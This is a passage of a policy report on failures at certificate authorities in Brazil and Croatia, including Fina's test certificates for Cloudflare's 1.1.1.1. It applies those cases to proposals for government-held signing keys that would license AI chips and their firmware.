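Certisign should have had a separate audit. At the August 2024 meeting, ITI's director of audit said that every licensed CA is audited each year and must periodically change its audit firm and team. The minutes contain no results for Certisign, and nobody cited any in the incident discussion. EY's *Independent Assurance Report* on the company covers July 2018 to June 2019, more than five years before the incident. It is unclear who last audited Certisign before November 2024, or whether that auditor had seen the faults zlint found.

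ITI also accredits the firms that audit its root. They need WebTrust accreditation too, which limits how far ITI could favour a lenient firm. Only three firms in Brazil had both accreditations in 2024. Public procurement rules prevent ITI from changing firms as often as the licensed CAs must, although its audit firm has to rotate staff. A clean WebTrust audit also exempts a government CA from Microsoft's rule restricting such CAs to government domains, so that rule may not have applied to this root.

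### The v10 root since the incident

Microsoft makes its own removals in February and August, according to its *Release notes*. In February 2025, it announced that it would reject new certificates from a group of roots belonging to Entrust, a commercial CA, but it took no action against the Brazilian root. Firefox never trusted v10 for websites, but it is unclear whether Windows still does in late 2026.

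Brazil's root has changed purpose. A second resolution, of 31 October 2024, created new certificate types for equipment and specific applications and set 31 December 2026 as the last day on which licensed CAs may issue two older types, A1 and A3, under v10. ITI's *Nota Técnica Nº 17/2025/CGNPE/DAFN* (2025) explains that CAs wanting to continue under the new rules need new intermediates, at 260,000 reais each. The existing intermediates would have lasted until 2032. The industry's association asked for an exemption because the CAs had not chosen the change. The Comitê Gestor da ICP-Brasil agreed unanimously in October 2025, and its *Ata de Reunião Ordinária* (2025) puts the number of affected CAs at four.

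## Croatia, 2024 to 2026: test certificates that yearly audits did not catch

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Croatia's Financial Agency, known as Fina, signed 13 certificates for internet addresses that belonged to two American companies, Cloudflare and Oracle, without asking either for permission. As in Brazil, outsiders found the certificates in public logs. Unlike Certisign, Fina answered at least some of the questions that followed. Its answers help explain why neither its own periodic checks nor its yearly outside audits had caught the certificates.

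### A state agency that Windows trusted

When Fina applied to join Firefox's root store in about 2018, Mozilla recorded it as a government agency and marked that entry as verified. The Croatian Parliament's website hosts Fina's annual business report for 2025 (Fina, 2026). Fina also has some features of a company, since it appears in the register of Zagreb's commercial court, according to TÜViT's *Audit Attestation FINA AA2018083101* (2018). It sells certificates to businesses and citizens and uses a separate intermediate to sign for state bodies.

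Microsoft had included Fina's root certificate in the Windows root store, so Edge and other programs that rely on that store accepted Fina's website certificates. Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not, as CyberInsider's *Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 DNS privacy risked by unauthorized certificates* reported.

Fina's application to Mozilla, *Add Fina Root CA certificate*, which pma filed for the agency, had stalled over paperwork. The first audit letters did not state the period they covered or identify the audited certificates by their fingerprints. A later letter was out of date, and the auditor, Bureau Veritas, had not posted it on its own website as Mozilla required. Fina then promised a self-assessment for October 2021 but did not deliver it until about 2022. As in the Indian case, Firefox users were protected partly because the applicant was slow.

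### Thirteen certificates

Twelve of the certificates covered 1.1.1.1, where Cloudflare runs a public DNS resolver, which translates domain names into the numerical addresses that computers connect to. A device that encrypts its queries may check that the resolver's certificate lists its numerical address, because the device cannot look up a name before it reaches a resolver. The thirteenth covered 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle.

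Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists the twelve certificates. Each was valid for a year and also contained domain names such as test1.hr, most of them unregistered. One named its holder as "TEST D.D.", a fictional company in Zagreb. Fina classed the certificates as organisation-validated, a type in which the CA vouches for the holder's identity and control of the address, but it had verified neither.

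Fina revoked five of the twelve within 33 minutes of signing them. The other seven stayed valid for between nine days and more than three months:

| Signed | Time until Fina revoked it |
|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | 42 days |
| 4 October 2024 | 33 days |
| 15 October 2024 | 22 days |
| 24 May 2025 | 102 days |
| 28 June 2025 | 19 days |
| 18 July 2025 | 48 days |
| 26 August 2025 | 9 days |

In *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Fina's representative, Perincic, explained that staff had made the certificates to test the live signing system and entered the addresses by mistake. The evidence mostly supports this. An attacker trying to impersonate Cloudflare would be unlikely to invent a company called TEST or let Fina publish the certificates in logs. Engineers also often use 1.1.1.1 as a dummy address in labs and documentation, a habit Cloudflare has complained about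 for years.

Staff entered the address on ten different days over 18 months, so they probably thought any address would do for a test, rather than entering it by mistake. On the morning of 6 November 2024, Fina revoked the three certificates from September and October within five minutes, which suggests that a person was going through them and had an early chance to notice the problem. Staff then signed six more for 1.1.1.1.

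Fina attributed the certificates to an intermediate called RDC 2020. But one from 2 November 2024, which Cloudflare published in full, was signed by an older intermediate, RDC 2015. The practice therefore involved at least two of Fina's signing keys.

### What an attacker could have done

To exploit one of these certificates, an attacker would have needed its private key, a victim whose software trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's connection to 1.1.1.1. About 60 per cent of queries to Cloudflare's resolver are unencrypted, and an attacker who could intercept them would not need a certificate. The danger was therefore to Windows users who had chosen to encrypt their queries. Most programs that send encrypted DNS queries don't require Certificate Transparency timestamps.

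An attacker running a false resolver could have read which sites the victim looked up, blocked some of them, and redirected any connection that lacked its own protection. Unmitigated Risk warned that the attacker could have gone on to control secure web sessions and steal logins. That overstates the risk, because although a false resolver can send a browser to the wrong server, the browser still checks that server's certificate, and Fina had not signed one for the victim's bank.

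Fina told Cloudflare that the private keys had never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them before it revoked the certificates. Cloudflare could not verify this. Fina gave Oracle the same assurance about the key for 2.2.2.2. Public records show when a CA revoked a certificate, but a deleted key leaves nothing to inspect, and someone could have copied it before it was deleted. Fina published no deletion records or witness statement.

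Cloudflare could only look for signs of abuse. It would probably have missed an interception close to the victim, such as in a café or at an internet provider. An attacker farther away would have needed to divert traffic by announcing a false route to 1.1.1.1, and Cloudflare found no evidence of this in past routing records. Such diversions are plausible, though. During an outage on 14 July 2025, the Indian operator Tata Communications announced a route for the block of addresses that includes 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare considered the announcement unrelated to the outage, and nothing links it to Fina, but two of the test certificates were valid that day.

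### Eighteen months in the public logs

The first report appeared on Hacker News, a technology forum, on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, two people alerted Cloudflare through its programme for reporting security flaws, but its staff misjudged both reports. On 3 September, Cloudflare's team finally noticed a message on a mailing list about Certificate Transparency. The same day, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) alerted Mozilla's policy forum to three certificates that were still valid.

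Cloudflare runs Certificate Transparency logs and sells a service that alerts customers when a certificate for their domain appears, but it missed its own case. It gave three reasons. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates covering IP addresses. It received too many notices about its own names for staff to review by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Because of the volume of notices, it had not switched on alerts for all its domains.

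Anyone could have found the evidence in the logs, but for a year and a half nobody with a reason to care acted on it. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky, because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs and many DNS programs would still have accepted them. In its first message to Cloudflare, Fina wrote that staff had made an error with the addresses "and as such they were published". Fina almost seemed to regret the logging, though publishing the certificates was the part it had handled correctly.

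About nine hours after Cloudflare's warning, Microsoft replied that it was blocking the certificates it had identified. Fina revoked the last certificates the next morning, 4 September. Firefox had never trusted Fina, so Ben Wilson of Mozilla had no authority over it, but he suggested that it file a public incident report. Fina filed one that day and gave the source of the disclosure as "Self Reported", although Cloudflare and Microsoft had both contacted it first.

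### More faulty certificates

Fina's first report mentioned only 1.1.1.1. Christopher Kunz, who followed the case, found the certificate for 2.2.2.2. Fina's own dates suggest that staff signed it within six minutes of the last one for 1.1.1.1. Another participant, Wayne, searched a public database and listed seven more certificates that were still valid:

- three for private network addresses beginning with 10;
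- one for the internal names "finadok" and "spoint2013";
- two with spaces inside the domain name;
- one with an underscore, which the rules forbid.

Wayne added that listing everything Fina had done wrong would take a long time. None of these faulty names begins with "test", so test procedures do not explain them. While Mozilla was considering its application, Fina had confirmed that it did none of the things on Mozilla's forbidden list, which included issuing certificates for local names and private addresses.

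On 19 September, Zhang pointed out that Fina still had not revoked them and asked why the report left them out. Perincic answered that Fina had concentrated on the certificates for 1.1.1.1 and 2.2.2.2 because they posed the greatest threat, and that it was now looking for others with the same faults. This was a reasonable priority for the first few days, but Fina never added a count of the other faulty certificates to its action plan, and the total in its full report stayed at 13.

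Participants also disputed the reason Fina gave for the revocations. It had used a code meaning that the website or address was no longer in operation, but 1.1.1.1 plainly still was. Kunz preferred the code for certificates whose checks nobody should rely on. Stephan Verbücheln wanted the one for a compromised key, since a stranger had held a working key for Cloudflare's address. Matthew McPherrin objected that nothing had been wrong with the key itself. Verbücheln replied that a CA's main duty is to the public, not its customers. Fina's report suggests that the agency saw its duty differently. Under "Where we got lucky", Perincic wrote that there had been no threat to the agency's subscribers. The people at risk were users of Cloudflare's resolver.

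### The clause that allowed the tests

Fina's practice statement for website certificates had allowed internal test certificates since version 1.4, which took effect on 10 June 2019. By version 1.12, the permission was in the third paragraph of section 9.17. In another section, Fina committed to following the Baseline Requirements, which have no exception for test certificates signed with a trusted key. Fina's certificate policy also required it to check that each applicant controlled any IP address in the certificate.

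Peter Cooper, a participant in the discussion, asked how the clause had remained in the document alongside that commitment, and which audit could have caught it. Perincic said Fina had based the clause on section 6.9.2 of an ETSI standard that provides for test certificates, and that Fina reviewed the document at least once a year. Permission to issue test certificates would not necessarily allow a CA to issue them for other people's addresses. Fina could have tested its live system with one of the several domains it owned.

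The clause also lacked the details that would have made it safe. Perincic conceded that Fina had not defined which addresses staff could enter, how they should publish the certificates or how soon they had to revoke them. He blamed turnover among the people responsible for procedures and said new employees had not received enough training.

In September, Wilson asked for a full description of the old test procedure, including who approved the certificates and how staff chose the addresses. After about two months and several reminders, Fina replied with a table of corrective measures but did not describe the approvals or explain who had picked 1.1.1.1.

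### A sample from an incomplete list

Fina checked a sample of its certificates, as the rules required, but drew it only from certificates that customers had ordered. Perincic said the agency had left out the test certificates "by oversight", because it issued them rarely and only for internal use. Under its practice statement, a certificate counted as a test if the first part of its domain name began with "test". An employee could therefore have kept a certificate out of the review by choosing such a name, though nobody has suggested that anyone did so on purpose.

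Using the formula from the Chinese case, a random 3 per cent sample of a complete list would have had about a 33 per cent chance (1 − 0.97^13) of including at least one of the 13 certificates. The exponent counts only the bad certificates on the list, so if none of them are listed, the chance is zero however large the sample.

| Share of the list that Fina checks | Chance of finding one if all 13 are on the list | Chance if none of them is |
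|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33% | 0% |
| 10% | 75% | 0% |
| 25% | 98% | 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

At a CA this small, a complete list would have given somewhat better odds than those in the first row. Unmitigated Risk counted about 201 unexpired certificates in September 2025. If Fina signed 50 in a quarter, 3 per cent would be 1.5, so it would have had to check two. Checking two of 50, or 4 per cent, raises the chance of catching at least one of the 13 to about 41 per cent.

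Unmitigated Risk argued that, over enough audits, ordinary sampling should have picked up at least one of these certificates unless Fina was deliberately hiding them. This holds only if the auditors sampled from a complete list. Fina left the certificates off the list by mistake, which had the same effect as hiding them, and auditors would not have found them even by sampling that list every quarter for ten years.

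The remedy is to check the list before sampling from it. An auditor could have downloaded every logged Fina certificate and compared them with the agency's list, which would have exposed the test certificates as a group. There were also few enough certificates to read them all, as at CNNIC. The public logs alone would not have been enough, because Fina did not log 33 qualified certificates used for payment services, so the best comparison would also have included the signing system's records.

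Private CAs have had similar trouble with tests. After Symantec mis-issued test certificates, it hired Deloitte, which analysed about 2.18 million active certificates, according to a Mozilla incident record. *Certainly* (djeffery, 2026) reports that 5,868 certificates from a capacity test lacked some or all of their audit log entries. Certainly, a private CA, found the gap during its annual WebTrust audit, so an audit can catch an incomplete record if someone compares the certificates with the logs.

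### No automated check

Fina also signed website certificates without linting, the kind of check that zlint had performed on the Brazilian certificate. Mozilla had asked for the results of such tests years earlier, during Fina's application. Perincic said Fina had trouble setting up the process and had relied on "increased attention" instead.

Fina read the Baseline Requirements as calling for linting before the CA signs anything, even the preliminary certificate that it sends to the logs. Its software could produce only signed preliminary certificates, so Fina postponed linting until it had a new system, expected in the second quarter of 2026. Daniel McCarney, another participant, found this surprising because CAs that issue more than 10 million certificates a day manage to lint them. After he and others objected, Fina got linting working on its existing system by 12 December 2025. It could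 evidently have added an imperfect check much sooner, while it waited for the new system.

Linting would have caught the private addresses, the bare names and the spaces. It would not have detected that 1.1.1.1 belongs to Cloudflare, because the software checks a certificate's form and not who controls an address. But some of the twelve certificates also contained bare names such as "test6" and "ssltest5", which would normally have triggered an error.

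Under its stopgap, Fina revokes any signed preliminary certificate that fails the check and does not send it to the logs. Outsiders therefore cannot see how often Fina's system produces bad certificates unless Fina tells them.

### What the auditors attested

Fina said that outside auditors examined its services every year and before any significant change. If they did, they had six chances to read the test clause between 2020 and 2025. Finding it required no sampling, because the clause was in a public document they had to review.

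Bureau Veritas' *Audit Attestation* (2020), which covers 3 June 2019 to 2 June 2020, is the attestation closest to the clause's introduction. It certifies that Fina met the requirements of eIDAS, with "no critical non-conformities identified", which does not rule out faults that the auditors considered less than critical. They worked from version 1.5 of the practice statement for ordinary website certificates, and that version presumably still contained the clause.

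The certified services were also narrower than the list of documents. They were qualified certificates for signatures, seals and websites, along with time stamps, whereas the later test certificates were ordinary ones. The attestation lists eIDAS and ten ETSI standards as its criteria. It does not list the Baseline Requirements separately, although ETSI's rules for website certificates draw on them. An auditor who compared the clause with the ETSI provision for tests might have found no problem.

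Fina's *Legislation, Documents and Conformance Certificates* lists a more recent audit summary and attestation dated 23 June 2025. By that day, Fina had signed eight of the 13 certificates, and one of them was still valid. If the audit year still began in early June, as it had in 2020, the certificates fell into three periods:

| Audit year | Test certificates for 1.1.1.1 or 2.2.2.2 |
|---|---|
| June 2023 to June 2024 | 1 |
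| June 2024 to June 2025 | 7 |
| June 2025 to June 2026 | 5 |

Auditors had therefore probably finished two annual audits covering periods in which Fina signed test certificates before anyone reported the problem. The public record doesn't show how many certificates they examined or where they got their list. If they used the same list Fina drew its own samples from, even a careful auditor would have missed the test certificates. But anyone could have got a better list by searching the public logs for Fina's name.

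### A new auditor after three months

Fina informed the Croatian body that supervises trust services under eIDAS on 4 September. On 16 September, the supervisor accepted Fina's proposed measures and asked for a new audit as soon as possible. According to Perincic, the auditor had to be one that had never examined Fina before. This was sensible because a firm that had certified Fina would have had a reason to defend its earlier work. The supervisor was a public body overseeing a state agency, an arrangement that had been a reason for doubt in India. In this case it asked for more than the incident strictly required, but only after outsiders had found the certificates.

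Although the audit was meant to happen as soon as possible, arranging it took three months. As a public body, Fina had to buy the audit under national procurement law, and many of the auditors it approached had no free dates. It signed a contract in December with TayllorCox, a firm in Prague. A private CA would also have had to wait for a free auditor, but it could have hired the first one available.

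| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 September 2025 | The supervisor asks for the audit |
| 15 December 2025 | TayllorCox starts reviewing documents |
| 12 January 2026 | The on-site audit begins |
| 10 February 2026 | Fina receives the report and the attestation letter |
| 11 February 2026 | Fina sends the report to the supervisor |

In the meantime, Fina stopped issuing internal test certificates but did not announce a halt to ordinary ones. In November 2025 it replaced the practice statement with version 1.13, which treats every certificate as a customer certificate. This closes the gap in the sampling if staff follow the definition when they compile the list.

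The new audit was to cover the Baseline Requirements by name, as well as eIDAS and the ETSI standards. TayllorCox published its attestation letter, but the full report, which should contain any detailed findings, went to the supervisor. Perincic announced in updates that the audit was complete but did not say what it had found. Fina had marked it "Completed" in late January, when the auditors finished their visit, although its own criterion for completion was confirmation that it complied, and the report did not arrive until February. Outsiders cannot tell from this record whether TayllorCox examined the old test certificates, looked for evidence that Fina had destroyed the keys, or found further faults.

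### Microsoft and the root

Croatian experts Marko Rakar and Lucijan Carić called the incident an unprecedented breach of trust, according to ICTbusiness' *Croatian Agency Created Havoc in DNS Services*. The article's comparison with DigiNotar is too strong, because there is no sign that anyone broke into Fina or used its certificates against real people.

Unmitigated Risk made a better argument for removing Fina's root, which was that a CA with about 200 website certificates clearly did not meet Microsoft's requirement to offer broad value to Windows users and the internet community. Removal could still cause disruption, because Fina's certificates for electronic signatures chain to the same root. As with the Brazilian root, Microsoft could instead have refused new website certificates and left the other uses alone.

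Microsoft has published no such decision. The release notes it had posted by June 2026 listed no notice after 4 September 2025, the day after it promised to block the certificates. Microsoft therefore seems to have taken no action against the root in its February round of removals. It is unclear whether Windows still trusts the root for websites in December 2026.

If it does, Microsoft's new requirement to disclose incidents publicly would apply to Fina's next incident. Fina was already expected to update its Bugzilla report every week, but it stopped posting updates several times. In March 2026, a participant said the missed updates were a separate incident that Fina should report, and asked it to file a closing statement if it considered the matter resolved. The original report was still open then.

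Fina remains in the European system. In late November 2026 its website still listed its conformity certificates for qualified and ordinary website certificates, including attestations from before and after the incident. Article 45 of eIDAS requires browser makers to recognise qualified website certificates. Fina has also prepared a new intermediate, RDC 2025, under the same root, which is valid until 2035.

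## What a government-held signing authority for AI chips would change

AI chips depend on signatures much as browsers do. Before a chip starts, it can check who signed its firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware). It could also require a signed licence before doing any work. A chip signing authority is whoever holds the keys for those signatures. Today, chipmakers sign the firmware. Several proposals would have a government sign licences, and some would give governments a say over firmware too.

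### How a chip checks a signature

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple form of "offline licensing" that makers might be able to add to existing chips. It works roughly like this:

1. The chip checks that the chipmaker signed the firmware.
2. It compares the firmware's version number with a counter that can only go up, so the owner can't go back to an older version that has no licence check.
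3. It starts the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key.
4. It looks for a licence, a small file with a device ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The regulator's signature must be valid, the device ID must match the chip, and the licence number must be higher than any the chip has already used.
5. It records the licence number and starts work, counting down the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

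Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can copy the licence file onto it by hand. Someone with the right equipment could still defeat the licence check by tampering with the hardware, but Petrie thought this would be hard to do reliably on thousands of chips.

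The regulator's key is inside firmware that the chipmaker signs, so the maker's key ranks above it, much as a root ranks above an intermediate. The two keys also give their holders different powers:

| | Licence key | Firmware key |
|---|---|---|
| Enable | License chips that should not run, such as smuggled ones | Sign firmware that skips the licence check |
| Disable | Withhold new licences until the old ones run out | Sign firmware that refuses to work |
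| Restrict | Grant smaller allowances | Add rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run |
| Alter | Nothing except the allowance | Change anything the firmware controls, including what the chip records |

New firmware has no effect until somebody installs it. But an authority that held the keys for signing both firmware and licenses could refuse to license any chip that lacks the latest version, which would make the update hard to decline.

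### Proposals for a government role

Petrie built on two reports from January 2024. In one, the research organisation RAND looked for technical features that might justify exempting some chips from US export controls. In the other, *Secure, Governable Chips*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a security module that would block a chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

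Later papers suggested wider uses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares licences to temporary passwords and suggests them for chips exported to countries where theft or smuggling is likely. An unlicensed chip could shut down or slow down. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a national regulator or treaty body would set computing quotas and could halt AI development by refusing to renew licences, a "pause button" for chips already in use.

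Other researchers have tried to avoid giving this power to one government. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes "flexHEG" chips, with a tamper-proof enclosure and an extra processor that verifies how the chip is used and can enforce rules. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the chips would accept new firmware or rules only if all, or a large fraction, of the parties to an agreement had signed them. A country that makes its own chips could still leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones, but the other parties would have time to react.

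### What exists and what Congress is considering

The existing parts of such a system belong to the chipmaker. Nvidia's documentation for the H100, a widely used AI chip, describes firmware checks, protection against loading older firmware, and a way to revoke keys. Petrie inferred that the H100 had the main features needed for licensing, though he could not tell how much secure memory was free to record used licences. No government is known to hold a key that AI chips need to run.

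US legislators are closer to requiring tracking than licensing. On 3 December 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed including three chip bills in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that the chair's was the last approval the bills needed. None of the three was law by then. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. Only the third, the Chip Security Act, deals with tracking. A House committee had approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

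*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would add a version of that act to the House defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way to verify whether exported chips have been illegally diverted. The department could choose site audits, company attestations or signals that reveal a chip's location. The amendment would not create a licensing key or cover chips in the United States.

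An earlier version would have had the department assess slower performance or a kill switch as further mechanisms, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*. Under the June text, nothing in the act may be read as directing the department to require a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports it, claims that the bill forbids such mechanisms. That goes too far, because the clause only limits how officials may read this law, and another clause preserves their other export-control powers. The final text may differ.

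In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) disclaims legal expertise but sensibly criticizes the bill's "periodic" inspections because inspectors who arrive on schedule give people time to move the evidence. A yearly audit has the same problem.

### Nvidia and the Chinese government

Nvidia opposes remotely disabling chips but has become more open to tracking them. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the tracking, although their industry association had called it potentially infeasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin,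 *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool is meant to prove where chips are, and a new compliance chief will report to Nvidia's chief executive and board (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026).

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects to stronger controls, arguing that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It compares such a switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with a back door for officials. The comparison is imperfect because a licence key would not decrypt anyone's data. The concern about a single point of failure does apply, since a thief with the only licence key could license any chip that accepts it. Nvidia's own firmware key carries a similar risk, although owners can decline a firmware update but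 could not decline a compulsory licence.

Nvidia published the statement in English and Chinese soon after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* identifies the regulator as the Cyberspace Administration of China, which administered CNNIC in 2015. Chow's (2026) *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* reports that Beijing also denounced the three American chip measures in July 2026. The regulator's questions concerned controls that foreigners might operate. It is unclear whether China would accept a system in which it held some of the keys.

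### A hypothetical licensing office

Suppose a ministry of industry runs a licensing office for 100,000 AI chips in 30 data centres. Each chip needs a new licence every month, so the office signs 1.2 million a year. The office's root key can approve other keys, and the chips accept licences and firmware signed with any approved key. They also accept firmware from the chipmaker, whose servers deliver most of the licences. Data centres without an internet connection receive their licences on a memory stick.

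Once a year, a private auditor reads the office's rulebook, inspects its vault and checks a random 3 per cent (36,000) of the licences in its register. Another department of the same ministry supervises the office and receives the audit report.

### A contractor with an unlimited test key

The office could hire a contractor to test a new licensing server and approve an unrestricted key for it, as CNNIC did for its Egyptian customer. If the contractor kept the key on a lab computer, an employee could use it to sell licences for smuggled chips.

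As with CNNIC, the auditor would have to examine every use of the root key in a complete log to find the approval of the contractor's key. The sample of 36,000 licences would not reveal the illicit ones, because they were never in the register, and the smugglers who bought them would not report them. Customs officers who seized a smuggled machine might notice that its licence was missing from the register, and the chipmaker might notice if the machine ever contacted its servers.

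The mildest sanction is an update that blocks only the contractor's key. Lawful users could install it and keep using their existing licences. The block would also have to cover firmware signatures, since anyone with the contractor's key could otherwise sign firmware that removes the block.

Smugglers would not install a firmware update that blocked the contractor's key, so their chips would go on accepting the key. When Google blocks a certificate, the update protects the people who receive it, but this update would work only if the smugglers it is meant to stop installed it.

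### A rulebook that permits test licences

Suppose the rulebook lets staff sign test licences without checking who owns the chip, much as Fina's practice statement allowed test certificates. Staff enter whatever device ID is convenient and keep these licences in a separate list.

An auditor who read the rulebook might object to the clause or only confirm that the office had followed it. As with Fina's own checks, the sample would miss the separate list.

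A harmless-looking test could disable a lawful chip. Suppose someone enters a working chip's ID, numbers the test licence 999,999 and lets the server deliver it. Under Petrie's numbering rule, the chip would reject monthly licences with lower numbers and stop working when the test allowance ran out. The owner would soon complain, and the office could fix the problem by numbering the chip's next licence 1,000,000. A test licence for a smuggled chip would produce no complaint, but if it passed through the chipmaker's servers, the chipmaker could catch it by checking it against a list of registered chips.

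Chips in data centres could refuse all test licences without affecting any lawful user. The office would need to sign test licences with a separate key so that the chips could reliably tell them from other licences.

### A sister agency that wants to inspect

A security agency in the same government could persuade the office to sign firmware that secretly copies data, in order to learn what a company is training. Technicians would then install the firmware in the company's data centre as a routine update. The French Treasury likewise used a state signature to inspect traffic, although the traffic was apparently its own staff's.

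The auditor would see that the right officials had approved a valid signature for a single recipient. An audit of procedures doesn't normally include reverse-engineering the firmware, and the agency might classify the entry anyway.

The company has the best chance of noticing. It could compare its firmware's digital fingerprint with that of the firmware other data centres received, provided the chipmaker publishes fingerprints. A part of the chip outside the firmware would have to calculate the fingerprint, because the inspection firmware could report a false one.

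The chipmaker could respond with a clean firmware version that raises the minimum version number, so the chips would reject the inspection firmware. The company would lose little more than the time needed to restart its machines. But the office could then sign another inspection version with a higher number. To prevent that, the chips would have to reject the office's firmware while still accepting its licences, which they cannot do if the office uses one key for both.

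### A supervisor that reports too few licences

Intruders copy the key the office uses to sign licences. The supervising department tells the chipmaker and foreign governments that the intruders signed four false licences, but they signed more than four.

The next audit might repeat the count of four in good faith, because the office would have no record of licences the intruders signed on their own computers. Google could challenge the Indian regulator's count because it had already seen forgeries missing from it, but here someone would have to find a fifth licence, perhaps on a seized machine in another country.

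A list of the four known licences would not justify a sanction. The office would have to create a new key and license all 100,000 registered chips with it, and the chipmaker could block the old key a month later. Lawful chips would keep running throughout, but the thieves could use the old key for another month, and any chips they kept away from updates would still accept it after that. The chipmaker could not easily switch keys without the ministry, because it might not know which chips were entitled to new licences.

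### Where the comparison with websites fails

A forged website certificate is useful only if somebody else's browser accepts it, so a stranger may notice the forgery. A signed licence or firmware image, by contrast, may go to one closed data centre and never leave. Outsiders would also hear far more about wrongful refusals than about wrongful approvals, because an owner whose chip stops working will complain at once, while an owner who receives a licence for a forbidden chip will keep quiet.

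Chips could require proof that the office has entered a licence in a public log, as Chrome does for certificates. Even an offline chip could verify the log's signature. But a readable log would reveal how many chips each company runs, and if the log hid the device IDs, outsiders could not tell whether an entry belonged to a smuggled chip.

Removing a bad signer may also be much harder than dropping a root from a browser. In Petrie's design, the regulator's key is in the firmware, so the chipmaker could replace it with an update, but the key that verifies the firmware may be fixed in the hardware. If a chip has only one such key and someone steals the matching private key, the only complete remedy may be to replace the chip. A chip that can revoke keys, such as the H100, is easier to fix, provided it has another key to fall back on.

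When a CA loses trust, its customers can get certificates from another, but chips that accept licences from a single office have no alternative. Distrusting the hypothetical office would therefore stop all 100,000 chips within about a month. Mozilla hesitated to remove the French root for fear of disrupting public services, and a chipmaker would have more reason to hesitate before distrusting the office.

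A CA also has to satisfy several root programs, whereas no one outside the government might assess the ministry's office. The chipmaker is most like a browser maker because it controls the firmware, but the government could forbid it to remove the office's key. Article 45 of eIDAS similarly restricts what browser makers may do in the EU. Foreign customers could refuse to buy the chips, but domestic data centres might have no other supplier.

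### Limits that the chip could enforce

A chip's owner can refuse updates, so limits on the signer should be built into the chip before anything goes wrong. These limits would work much like name constraints in a browser.

**Shared signing.** Petrie suggests having several regulators sign each licence, or a fraction of them such as two thirds. The choice affects both theft and deadlock. The last column below assumes that each key independently has a 5 per cent chance of theft:

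| Signatures needed | Refusals that block a licence | Chance that thieves can forge one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 0.25% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.01% |

Three offices in one ministry that share a contractor and a computer system are not independent, so their real risk would be closer to that in the first row. Signers in different countries would provide a stronger check, and their separate records would make it harder for one supervisor to under-report what the group had signed. The drawback is delay, and under a unanimous rule any one signer could stop everyone's chips or hold up an urgent security fix.

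*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes allowing different types of update to require different approvers. A security fix might then need fewer signatures than a new restriction. Somebody would still have to classify each update, and an agency might try to pass off inspection firmware as a security fix. The paper also calls for outsiders to be able to check how the system operates, which would help if they could examine the firmware itself.

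The chip could require **separate keys** for licences and firmware, and ignore test keys unless it is a lab chip. This would make test licences harmless in data centres and prevent the licensing office from signing inspection firmware. It is probably the easiest of the four limits to put in place, although it means more keys to guard and more procedures to audit. It achieves little if the same official controls all the keys.

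A chip could refuse any licence for more than a month's work. This would prevent a bribed clerk from signing a licence for ten years' work, but someone who stole the key could still sign a new licence every month. Short licences also make lawful users more dependent on the signing office, because their chips would stop within weeks if a cyberattack or a political dispute closed it. Users could store several licences in advance, but the government could then no longer halt their chips quickly in an emergency.

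The hardware also limits how short licence terms can be. One safe way to record used licences is in permanent memory, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each licence uses one bit, a chip with 60 spare bits and a five-year life cannot have licences shorter than a month on average. In his basic design, switching a chip off also forfeits the rest of its current allowance, so every restart would use another bit.

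**Listed devices.** Each licence in Petrie's design names one chip, but the key that signs it may work for every chip of that model. The chipmaker could apply something closer to a name constraint by signing a list of the chips that each key may license. The contractor's test key could then cover only twenty lab chips. But somebody would have to update the list whenever a chip changed hands or went to another country, and the chipmaker could see from it who owned each chip. Limiting a key to domestic chips would also leave domestic owners exposed, just as the French limit left visitors to .fr websites at risk.

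### When the chipmaker is the party to be checked

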